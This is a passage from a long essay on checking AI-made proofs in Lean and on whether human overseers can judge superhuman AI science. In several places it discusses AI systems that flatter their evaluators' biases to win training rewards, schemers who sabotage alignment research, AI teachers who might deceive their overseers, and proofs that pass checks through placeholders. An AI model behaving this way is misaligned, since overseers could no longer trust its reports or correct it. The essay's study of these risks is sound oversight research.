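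The most careful recent assessment comes from Project LANA, a group at ZEN University in Japan that began preparing in 2023 to turn the theory into code a computer can check. In July 2026, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the group reported that many of its members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In particular, the papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of one of the theory's basic quantities must agree. The group suspended judgement because it could not tell whether the step has a gap or its members do not yet understand it deeply enough.

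That admission is better evidence than the 2018 dispute that work is hard to judge across frameworks. The members have studied the theory for years, talk to Mochizuki, and show no wish to reject it, yet they still cannot tell whether a problem lies in the proof or in their own understanding of it.

### What a proof checker verifies

Referees had already struggled to check some proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then had a computer check every step, which took from 2003 to 2014.

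Most mathematicians who check proofs by computer now use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. The user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's notation. A large program translates them into a very small logical language, and a short program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier results. Only the kernel has to be right for the result to be reliable, but it has sometimes had faults. In the summer of 2026, one briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Programmers have therefore written the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

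The kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean's standard library, any number divided by zero is zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives zero if both are natural numbers. These conventions are convenient, but the second makes "*a* − *b* + *b* = *a*" false when *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. A reader who takes a formal statement for ordinary mathematics can therefore misunderstand what somebody has proved. A theorem can also be vacuously true. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

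Park's *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes two attempts to formalise an AI-made proof about distances between points in a plane. In one, the automated system lacked the algebraic number theory it needed and used placeholders instead, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. The other team finished only by assuming the two deepest results that the proof depends on. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has suggested four questions for any proof that people describe as verified in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

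Software can now help with the last three. Lean's Comparator, released in June 2026, re-checks proofs independently. A person still has to answer the first question, but often has little to read. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a human checker has to examine twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

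People can disagree about even a short statement. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Lean confirmed the logic, and members of the community verified the proof with checkers they had built. But mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original question, Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports. Outsiders cannot have that debate if a company doesn't publish the statement. In October OpenAI announced that it had formalised a proof that certain quantum field theories exist but released no details. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that he could not tell what "existence" meant in the announcement.

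### What a checker could do for the abc dispute

A formal statement of the abc conjecture would fit in a few lines and would need only addition, prime factors and powers, with no mention of Mochizuki's theory. If Lean accepted a complete proof of that statement, Scholze could be sure that the conjecture is true without learning the theory.

Before Lean can check the proof, somebody has to write it out in Lean, including Corollary 3.12. An author who uses two copies of an object in Lean has to specify how one corresponds to the other, so the identifications that Scholze and Stix questioned would have to be explicit. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) includes the identification of copies among the misunderstandings it analyses. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) treats Lean as a means of communication as well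 as verification. It contains skeletal code for the disputed part of the argument, but this outline is not yet a proof that Lean has checked.

The labour of formalising a proof is becoming less of an obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. But many mathematicians already understood that proof. For Mochizuki's proof, Project LANA is still trying to put the remaining points of contention into a form that anyone could translate into code. A successful formalisation would settle the dispute in Mochizuki's favour, but if attempts keep failing, his supporters could still blame the translators.

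### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of its strongest ChatGPT service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, claims to have completely solved 63 per cent of the 372, and supplied full Lean proofs for 42 per cent (roughly 156).

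Mathematicians quickly found results to admire. One 199-page manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, holds that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a region whose width shrinks towards zero. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the number theorist Alex Kontorovich as writing that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal. Outsiders could check the claim easily, because its formal statement has nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

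OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. thezvi notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements as a whole matched the original problems.

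Woit's *Slopocalypse* called OpenAI's release of proofs a disorganised mess and said some of them were wrong. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, shared its statement. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports a milder response from an advisory group that OpenAI had consulted, which described the release as the start of a process and said that people need time to understand the work.

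Most of these complaints were about the number of manuscripts, their errors and their poor writing. The closest to a failure of comprehension appears in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), which relays the mathematician Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. New concepts may have been the cause, but bad exposition is more likely, since OpenAI promised better exposition in future releases.

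The results that specialists examined most closely use familiar ideas. The zeta manuscript contains a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, was surprised that known methods could reach the result, which he said "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting" the full Riemann hypothesis. No mathematician seems to have reported that a new framework made any of the October manuscripts hard to follow.

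The plane-distance proof that Park discusses, which OpenAI announced in May 2026, came closer to crossing between frameworks. It uses tools from algebraic number theory, a remote part of mathematics, to address an old problem of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and simplified the argument in a companion paper published the same day. They could do so because people had developed those tools over the previous century and some of the nine already knew them.

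### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof. Xataka reports that every version of the kernel accepted the proof and that the formal statement uses a one-line definition already in the library.

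*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 printed pages, and Alpöge himself thinks much of it is unnecessary. He also admitted that he has a limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Mochizuki's proof is about a hundredth as long, and a small group of specialists say they understand it, but most of their colleagues have not accepted it in fourteen years. A judge who has adopted none of a proof's concepts can establish that its conclusion is true if the conclusion is in shared terms and somebody has written every step in a form that a machine can check.

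Such a judge learns nothing about why the conclusion is true or what else the method might prove. Lean also can't help anyone decide whether a theorem matters, since it checks a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in the same way as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was important long before Alpöge's announcement, and they had chosen and stated the open problems that OpenAI gave its model.

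Marcus's *Two critical updates re* discusses a July 2026 lecture in which Tao warned of "proof indigestion" and distinguished solving open problems from building theory. An AI system that built a theory would introduce its own definitions and prove theorems about them. Lean could confirm that the theorems follow, but mathematicians would have to learn the definitions before they could judge whether those definitions were worth having. Conceptual research often has no proofs or tests, in which case judges would not have even a check like Lean's.

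## Would human overseers judge superhuman science by outdated criteria?

According to Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, the human part in some AI research has already shrunk largely to setting the goal, instructing the system and supervising it. That makes the supervision matter more. An overseer is a person or institution that judges an AI system's work, and whose verdict decides whether anybody uses the work or rewards the system for it. Superhuman science is research by AI systems that exceeds what the best human experts could produce. If overseers judge it as many seventeenth-century physicists judged Newton's gravity, they may fault it by standards that the new work has made obsolete. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

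1. An AI system that is better at science than people are will form concepts that people do not have.
2. Its overseers learned what good work looks like inside the older framework, and they judge by those criteria.
3. They will therefore give low marks to correct work in the new concepts, and high marks to wrong work that suits the old criteria.
4. If developers use these marks as training rewards, the system will learn to please the old criteria.

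The computational biologist Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), thinks that AI systems may state their discoveries in concepts that do not match human ones, and in forms that suit other AI systems better than human readers. He cites Kuhn and warns that paradigm shifts, which used to take generations, could happen within years or months. He mainly fears that useful discoveries will go unnoticed in output that no human institution can interpret, so he wants researchers to build software that explains AI findings to people.

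In an essay that followed his interview with the quantum computing pioneer Michael Nielsen, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train systems to make big conceptual breakthroughs, because scientists recognise such breakthroughs only decades or centuries later. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

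*Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and AI agents do research together, adds that the criteria for validating a result may be unstable when researchers are looking for a new paradigm. It lists "proxy optimization" among the main risks of such work. The term usually means improving a stand-in measure at the expense of what it stands for.

### A gap in skill is a different problem

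In *The Industrialization of Research*, Carter and Jeannot (2026) both compare future science to chess, where the best programs choose moves that grandmasters cannot explain. Jeannot fears that scientists will end up with theories that predict experiments very accurately but that nobody understands.

Chess is a poor model of the problem Kuhn described, because grandmasters and programs are judged by the same standard of winning. The organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship ended the contest in 2024, saying that people could no longer beat the top programs. People could see this without understanding the programs' concepts. Carter himself notes that a chess program cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a scientific system could change the concepts people use to describe the world.

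Asking what the judge lacks helps distinguish a gap in skill from a gap between frameworks. A mathematician who cannot read a 60,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs more time, or a computer that checks the proof. Christiaan Huygens, one of the best physicists in Europe, had enough time and ability, but he rejected Newton's attraction between particles because his standards required a mechanical cause.

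Most current worries about reviewing AI research concern skill, volume or honesty. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) gives three reasons why reviewers cannot adequately evaluate the justifications that AI systems offer. The justifications may not reflect how the system reached its result, there are too many of them, and reviewers lack the means to detect errors peculiar to AI. All three problems could arise with a system that used only familiar concepts. Jeannot also predicts that laboratories with advanced AI and everyone else will become less "commensurable" as they lose a shared language, but he blames unequal access to equipment.

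These problems may cause more trouble in practice than incommensurability. More reviewers, better records and automatic checks would help with them, but would not have helped Huygens.

### Do systems trained on human writing leave human frameworks?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then refine them with human instructions and ratings, so their concepts are probably largely human. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, accept this but ask whether models also contain distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They separate this possibility from ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand, without a new framework, once stated.

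Part of their case is mathematical. A distinction among a model's internal states amounts to the set of states on one side of it. If there are *N* states, there are 2ᴺ such sets, so ten states allow 1,024 distinctions, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That is far more than anyone could describe. But Pierucci and colleagues point out that most of these sets are arbitrary, and the count, which would be the same for a rack of light switches with as many settings, does not show that a model uses any of the indescribable ones.

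Researchers who look inside models have so far mostly found familiar concepts, such as sentiment, location and the refusal of a request. Pierucci and colleagues think this may be because researchers usually start from a human concept and then search for it. They leave open whether models also have unfamiliar concepts, and suggest looking for internal structures that reliably affect a model's behaviour but that nobody can label consistently. Even if such structures exist, they might not make a model's science hard to judge. People also recognise faces and diagnose illnesses by cues they cannot name, and others can still check whether they were right.

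*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI models propose hypotheses close to existing ideas. The researchers extracted the question and background from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, had 26 language models propose hypotheses, and asked each paper's authors to rate a selection. The 6,749 scientists who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

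Models that don't reason before answering proposed similar ideas to one another, while reasoning models proposed more varied ones. Every model was less likely than the human authors to propose that one thing has no effect on another. However, the study gave the models little chance to propose a new framework, because it posed each question in the terms of an existing paper. It also predates the strongest systems of autumn 2026.

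The mathematics of that autumn is better evidence of what strong systems do, but it does not show them working outside human frameworks either. Even the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be hard to follow only because it is so long.

Jeannot doubts that language models can change a paradigm, because he thinks they recombine what they have learned. He proposes testing whether a system given all the scientific data available up to 1905 could discover special relativity. The history suggests that recombination could get quite far. Hendrik Lorentz already had the equations, and Henri Poincaré seems to have understood the principles from which Einstein derived them. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, the interview behind Patel's essay, Nielsen says that Poincaré nevertheless went on believing that some force shortens moving objects by squeezing them. Nielsen guesses that Poincaré's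 expertise got in his way. A system that had learned all the physics of 1905 might have the same difficulty.

The argument that an AI system's concepts must be largely human is much weaker for systems that learn from something other than human writing. According to Carter, AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess in under four hours and then beat every rival. A future system might learn chemistry in a similar way, from experiments and simulations.

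Carter also mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents gave up English in early 2026. But a private notation is not a new framework, and he concedes that the site has little to do with science. None of these cases, the latest from November 2026, clearly shows an AI system working in concepts that people cannot learn. Those who expect superhuman systems to do so rely mainly on analogy with past revolutions.

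### Which criteria go out of date

Only some of an overseer's criteria depend on a particular framework. The demand for a mechanical cause did, and so did Schuchert's assumption that the continents stay roughly where they are. But followers of both Ptolemy and Copernicus accepted that a theory must agree with the observed position of Mars, so a new framework could do little to make that criterion obsolete.

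Observations that would test a theory can arrive very late. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the earth moves round the sun. If it does, the nearer stars should seem to shift during the year, as a nearby tree shifts against distant hills when a walker passes it. Patel points out that nobody measured this shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. For the star he chose, the angle is roughly a ten-thousandth of a degree. Astronomers had accepted a moving earth long before then for other reasons, among which Nielsen singles out Newton's theory, which explained the planets, falling bodies and the tides with one law.

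Sensible criteria can also favour wrong work. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also turned by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allowed, so astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity. A panel of Newtonians in the 1860s would have had good reason to give the Vulcan hypothesis high marks, since the same kind of explanation had recently succeeded with Neptune.

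In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers, and most measurements came close. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an exception, and the theory looked worse when better measurements gave 35.46. Almost a century later, scientists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms, about three quarters with a weight near 35 and the rest near 37, which gives an average of 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. An overseer who judged theories by their accuracy would have rated Prout's theory poorly for most of the nineteenth century.

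In these cases the judges mainly lacked evidence, and being less attached to the old framework would not have given them any. Patel's history therefore shows that judges often can't tell early on which idea will succeed, but it doesn't show that their criteria are outdated. He concludes that science will need many AI systems with different biases, each pursuing its own idea for a long time. An overseer can be strict about such ideas when deciding only what people should believe, but not when a rejection would end the research. AI labour could make it cheaper to keep working on an unpopular theory, although telescopes and clinical trials would still cost money.

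There is some evidence that scientists also mark ideas down for being unfamiliar. In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated a hypothesis as more probable and feasible, but less novel, the more it resembled the one in their own paper. They were also more willing to adopt a hypothesis that resembled their own, even after allowing for those ratings. Each extra point for probability raised their willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for novelty.

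The higher probability ratings are not necessarily biased. These scientists had already studied the question, and if their own hypothesis was right, similar ones were more likely to be right too. Their greater willingness to adopt familiar ideas is harder to defend as a judgement about truth, but scientists also have practical reasons to prefer ideas that suit their laboratory's equipment and skills.

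### When marks become rewards

An AI system can learn what its judges like without intending to flatter them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system writes some correct papers in unfamiliar concepts, which get 4 out of 10, and some wrong papers in familiar concepts, which get 6. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each type of paper in proportion to its mark. The ratio of wrong papers to correct ones then grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. If the shares are equal at the start, the ratio after ten rounds is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so wrong papers make up 98 per cent of the output.

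A modest amount of testing would change this result. Suppose experiments settle a fraction *q* of the papers, and overseers give those papers 10 if they are correct and 0 if they are wrong. The average mark is then 6(1 − *q*) for wrong papers and 4(1 − *q*) + 10*q* for correct ones, so even overseers with outdated tastes would reward correct work more on average whenever *q* is above one sixth. But this assumes that the system cannot predict which papers somebody will test. If it can, it may learn to be right about those and to please its judges with the rest.

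In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "sycophancy" to mean AI output that plays to the biases and flaws of an evaluation process. He lists it among the failures to expect even from systems that are not deliberately working against people to gain power ("scheming").

Developers can already build a training reward from scientists' tastes. Bao and colleagues trained a language model on scientists' ratings of hypotheses, then showed it pairs that the same scientist had rated differently. In biology, the model picked the one the scientist had found more novel 69 per cent of the time and the one they had found more probable 67 per cent of the time. For comparison, reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on which of two submissions was better only 61 per cent of the time, though they were judging papers instead of hypotheses. A research system trained to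 score well with this model might also inherit the scientists' preference for ideas like their own. The accuracy figures do not show how strong that effect would be, because they measure only how well the model predicts scientists' ratings.

Adding more judges does not remove a bias they share. Suppose each judge's mark has an independent random error with variance *s*² and a shared bias *b*. The average of *n* marks then has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*. If *s* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, this error is 1.25 for one judge and 0.26 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25. Jeannot worries about this in AI systems that review AI-written papers, because the authors and reviewers may have learned from the same data and have the same blind spots.

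Training on human ratings also makes a system less likely to form new concepts, since it gets little reward for them. Overseers might then never see the work they would have misjudged, because nobody would make those discoveries, just as outsiders did not write certain papers while a leading scientist was alive. A reader commenting on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay applies this to astronomy, arguing that any checker trained on the data of 1543 would have penalised Copernicus.

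### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith's essay is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, but his reasons for optimism apply to science in general. He sorts research by how people can judge it, whatever kind of thinking produced it:

- In "number go up" research, the main question is whether a clear measure has improved, such as how well a language model predicts text.
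- In what he calls normal science, judges ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the mathematics is correct.
- In conceptual research, experiments and formal methods such as proof are little help, so people can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debate.

Carlsmith uses "normal science" more broadly than Kuhn did. Relativity was revolutionary in Kuhn's terms because it overthrew a paradigm. Carlsmith calls it a giant conceptual breakthrough but does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could evaluate it by its predictions and by formal methods. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work but a weak record in fields like philosophy, where disagreements persist.

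Mercury's orbit is a good counterexample to the claim that overseers must share a system's concepts before they can recognise correct work. General relativity accounted for the unexplained 43 seconds of arc per century in the orbit's precession, and a Newtonian could check that number against the observations without believing that matter curves space and time.

Special relativity fits the reply less neatly. Lorentz interpreted the equations as describing how motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, distorts measuring rods and clocks. Einstein held that time and length themselves depend on the observer's motion. Patel claimed in the interview that no experiment could tell these interpretations apart.

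Nielsen replied with the example of muons, unstable particles that form high in the atmosphere. A muon lasts about 2.2 microseconds on average, in which time light travels only 660 metres, so without special relativity fewer than one in a million should survive a journey of 10 kilometres. Experiments around 1940 found that fast-moving muons decay much more slowly, at the rate special relativity predicts. Nielsen supposed that Lorentz, who had died by then, would have patched his theory yet again, but thought the finding would have been a massive setback.

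By then, physicists had preferred Einstein's interpretation for decades. They could use prediction and mathematics to show that the equations were right, but they must have used other criteria, probably including simplicity, to choose between the two accounts of what the equations mean. Relativity therefore supports Carlsmith's view that people can judge whether a revolutionary theory works, but gives less support to the idea that they can judge everything about it by prediction and mathematics.

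Carlsmith also limits his optimism to AI research at the level of top human experts. He imagines a giant team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory, and doubts that they could do it even with help from AI. He says string theorists might be in the same position if the string theory were superhuman. They would lack the skill to judge the work, but they might not be able to distinguish that from a difference in frameworks.

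In a note to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether a team of Einsteins could convince other physicists of false theories if those physicists were on the lookout for it. He expects people to disagree about the answer, but thinks experiments and formal methods leave much less room for sabotage than argument alone.

Conceptual research remains the hard case, as Carlsmith acknowledges. In alignment, it includes theories about what an agent is and overall arguments that a system is safe to use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that handing such work to AI agents could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no agent is scheming. They attribute this risk to the many fuzzy tasks in alignment research that people find hard to supervise.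 Developers can repeat a failed training run, but Carlsmith notes that they may not get a second chance after a flawed safety argument.

### What a judge cannot check

Some commenters on the essay thought Carlsmith had underrated the difficulty. One had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The commenter's explanation was that the smaller figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Just repeating the experiments would produce the same two figures, so ordinary biology also depends on conceptual insight. Carlsmith replied that the judge does not have to supply the insight, because biologists could probably test this explanation if an AI system suggested it.

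The commenter then raised a more serious problem. If an AI system names a key idea that a paper is missing, a judge can usually check the claim, but there is no similar check if the system says that nothing is missing. Software security has the same asymmetry. Someone can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but no single demonstration can prove that it has none. Jeffreys faced the same problem over continental drift, since he could rule out Wegener's two forces but not every possible force.

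Carlsmith answered that developers face the same difficulty whenever they want good ideas from a system, such as a more efficient design for a language model. Such ideas are valuable, so he expects strong incentives to solve the problem. This hope is reasonable when developers can test the ideas they get. His answer is less help to an overseer who needs to notice when a system trained on human ratings has left out ideas its judges would have disliked.

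Another commenter thought the three classes were a distraction, and that all that matters is how easy a piece of work is to verify. In this commenter's view, some people can work out what is true from hints, elegance and consistency with what they already know. They must then gather external evidence until people without this insight give in, as happened with plate tectonics. The commenter thought bad philosophical ideas persist because nobody can collect this sort of evidence against them, as scientists can against bad scientific ideas. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he thought that experiments and formal methods were among the main things that make work easy to verify.

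The effect of Pitman's magnetic profile on geologists supports the commenter's point about evidence, but the point about insight is much easier to make in hindsight. Du Toit and Holmes look insightful because continents do move, but the physicists who thought they saw N-rays also trusted their own judgement. Geologists in the 1920s had no reliable way to tell which of their colleagues had insight, and overseers could have the same trouble with AI systems that disagree.

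### Four separate verdicts

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that evaluators of AI research report correctness, novelty, explanatory depth, significance and several other qualities separately, because a single score would hide the trade-offs between them. Separate reporting also makes it easier to see which qualities an overseer would need the new framework to judge.

Human overseers need to understand a new framework least when they judge its predictions. In the CASP contest, teams predict protein structures before the measured structures are released, and judges then compare the two. The judges do not need to know what concepts, if any, a team's program uses. This works whenever a theory's predictions are about something people can already measure.

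Usefulness is similar. Carter mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. He thinks AI discoveries may be different because metformin came from a long chain of human experiments, and he claims that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. But his example suggests that they need to interpret very little. Doctors have to know what to prescribe, to whom and in what dose, and a clinical trial can test the drug regardless of who or what proposed it. An explanation would still help them anticipate harms that appear only after the trial.

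Explanation is much harder to judge from outside. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned from about 180,000 structures that scientists had spent decades and several billion dollars measuring. Patel doubted that a model with over 100 million parameters explains anything the way general relativity does. Nielsen thought one could see AlphaFold as only a useful model, as a source of small explanations that researchers can extract, or as a new type of object that deserves to count as an explanation. Someone applying today's standards would probably choose the first. Nielsen found the last the most interesting. Physicists have changed their standards for explanation before, when they accepted gravity without a mechanical cause.

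How easily overseers can judge the importance of new work depends on whether it solves problems they already care about. Mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis, so they would recognize the importance of a proof, but astronomers in 1543 could not foresee what Copernicus's system would make possible. If an AI system's main achievement were to raise new questions, overseers would have to learn enough of its framework to see why those questions matter.

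| Verdict | What the overseer checks | Does the overseer need the new framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether later measurements agree with the forecast | No, if people can already measure what the theory predicts |
| Usefulness | Whether the drug, material or method works in a trial | No, apart from the instructions for using it |
| Explanation | Whether the theory shows why things happen as they do | Yes, and the overseer may also have to accept a new standard of explanation |
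| Importance | Which problems the work solves or opens up | No for problems people already have, yes for problems that only the new framework raises |

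## Can overseers learn a new framework from the system they are judging?

An overseer has to learn a new theory's concepts to judge its explanations or the questions that only it raises. In past scientific revolutions, scientists could learn such concepts from the theory's supporters. If an AI system forms the concepts, its overseers may be able to learn them only from the system whose work they are judging.

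### Persuasion, conversion and use

In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn distinguished persuasion from conversion. Persuading people means convincing them that another view is better than their own and ought to replace it. They can be convinced from outside the new theory, by its results or by a translation of its arguments. Conversion comes when they find that they are thinking in the new theory and no longer translating it. Kuhn held that nobody can convert just by deciding to, so a physicist could find the arguments for relativity convincing and still have to translate the theory to use it.

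People can also use a theory that has not persuaded them. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a French Academy of Sciences competition with a theory that light is a wave. One of the five judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. Poisson worked through Fresnel's mathematics and derived a consequence he thought absurd, that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Waves that pass the disc's edge all travel the same distance to that point, so they should arrive in step. François Arago, another judge, tried the experiment and saw the spot.

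The academy gave Fresnel the prize in 1819, although Poisson still doubted that light was a wave. Kuhn used the episode to explain why unexpected predictions are so persuasive. Fresnel had not foreseen the spot, so he could not have designed his theory to predict it.

### A single teacher with greater skill

Scientists who study a rival's theory usually have a choice of teachers. Britain and Germany were at war when Einstein published general relativity, so the British astronomer Arthur Eddington learned it mainly from Willem de Sitter, a Dutch astronomer who explained it in a series of articles. By 1918 Eddington had written his own account. A sceptic could compare the three versions and might find in one a weak step that another had glossed over.

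A theory is hard to judge when almost everyone who understands it learned it from its inventor, as with Mochizuki's proof. Overseers could ask a second AI system to explain the first one's theory, but the second system might have the same blind spots.

Scientists in past disputes were also about equally skilled. Poisson was one of the best mathematicians in Europe and found a consequence of Fresnel's theory that Fresnel had missed. People who judge a superhuman system are more like students, who often cannot tell whether a step they do not follow is wrong or just too hard for them. Students can usually rely on other experts to notice if their teacher is wrong, and most teachers do not need their students' approval. Developers who train a system on overseers' marks reward it for convincing the overseers, whether or not it is right.

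*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that science suits AI partly because nature does not try to deceive anyone who studies it. Overseers can rely on this when they run an experiment, but an AI system that teaches them a new framework might try to deceive them.

### How people judge work in other specialties

Scientists often judge work they could not have done themselves. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of physics Peter Galison argued that groups with different concepts can cooperate in what he called a trading zone. He took the idea from anthropologists' accounts of peoples who value the same goods differently but still trade them, often using a simplified mixed language.

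One of his cases is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where physicists and engineers developed radar during the Second World War. Radar sets carried microwaves through hollow metal pipes. Physicists described the waves with Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields, while radio engineers usually calculated with circuits. The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger and his colleagues found ways to represent a bend or obstacle in a pipe by an equivalent circuit. Engineers could use the circuit's values in their usual calculations and check them by measurement, without solving the field equations.

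This worked because the engineers had their own way to test what the physicists gave them. Overseers could trade with an AI system in the same way if it gave them predictions or materials to test. But those tests would not tell them whether its explanations were good, just as engineers did not learn from an accurate circuit why the fields behaved as they did.

The sociologist Harry Collins used the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk about a specialty as its members do without being able to do its research. He had spent more than thirty years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions, none of which required calculation. Nine specialists then compared the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven could not tell which answers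 were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

Overseers with this kind of expertise could question an AI system closely and notice evasive answers. But Collins learned from many physicists, who often disagreed. Around 1970 one of them, Joseph Weber, claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and by the late 1970s nearly all the others had rejected his claim. Somebody who had learned the subject only from Weber could have discussed it fluently and still been wrong about whether the waves had been detected.

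### A translation layer

Carter wants explanatory software that would act as a "translation layer" between human and machine science. Researchers would use it to evaluate AI findings and decide which to study further. He also wants tools for tracking where communities of AI scientists diverge from human science, and new public repositories for AI-made results. Preprint servers and protein databases are only partial precedents for these repositories.

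A separate explainer would partly solve the problem of having a single teacher, especially if a different developer built it and rewarded it for finding faults. But calling it a "translation layer" overstates what it could do. If Kuhn was right that some terms have no equivalent in the older vocabulary, the software would have to teach people new terms, which takes time and practice. A summary in familiar words could hide what is new about a theory, as the word "planet" did for followers of Ptolemy, who counted the sun as a planet but not the Earth.

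In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that AI systems will use mathematics that they can communicate to one another but cannot explain to people. People would then have difficulty recognising that a discovery had been made. Shalyt and colleagues suggest measuring how far the new structure compresses what it predicts, since a good theory replaces a long table of observations with a short rule. Overseers could measure this without learning the theory, but a false theory can also compress observations, as Ptolemy's system did. Shalyt and colleagues think physics will still need explicit theories that people can test.

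### What ultra-strong machine learning tests

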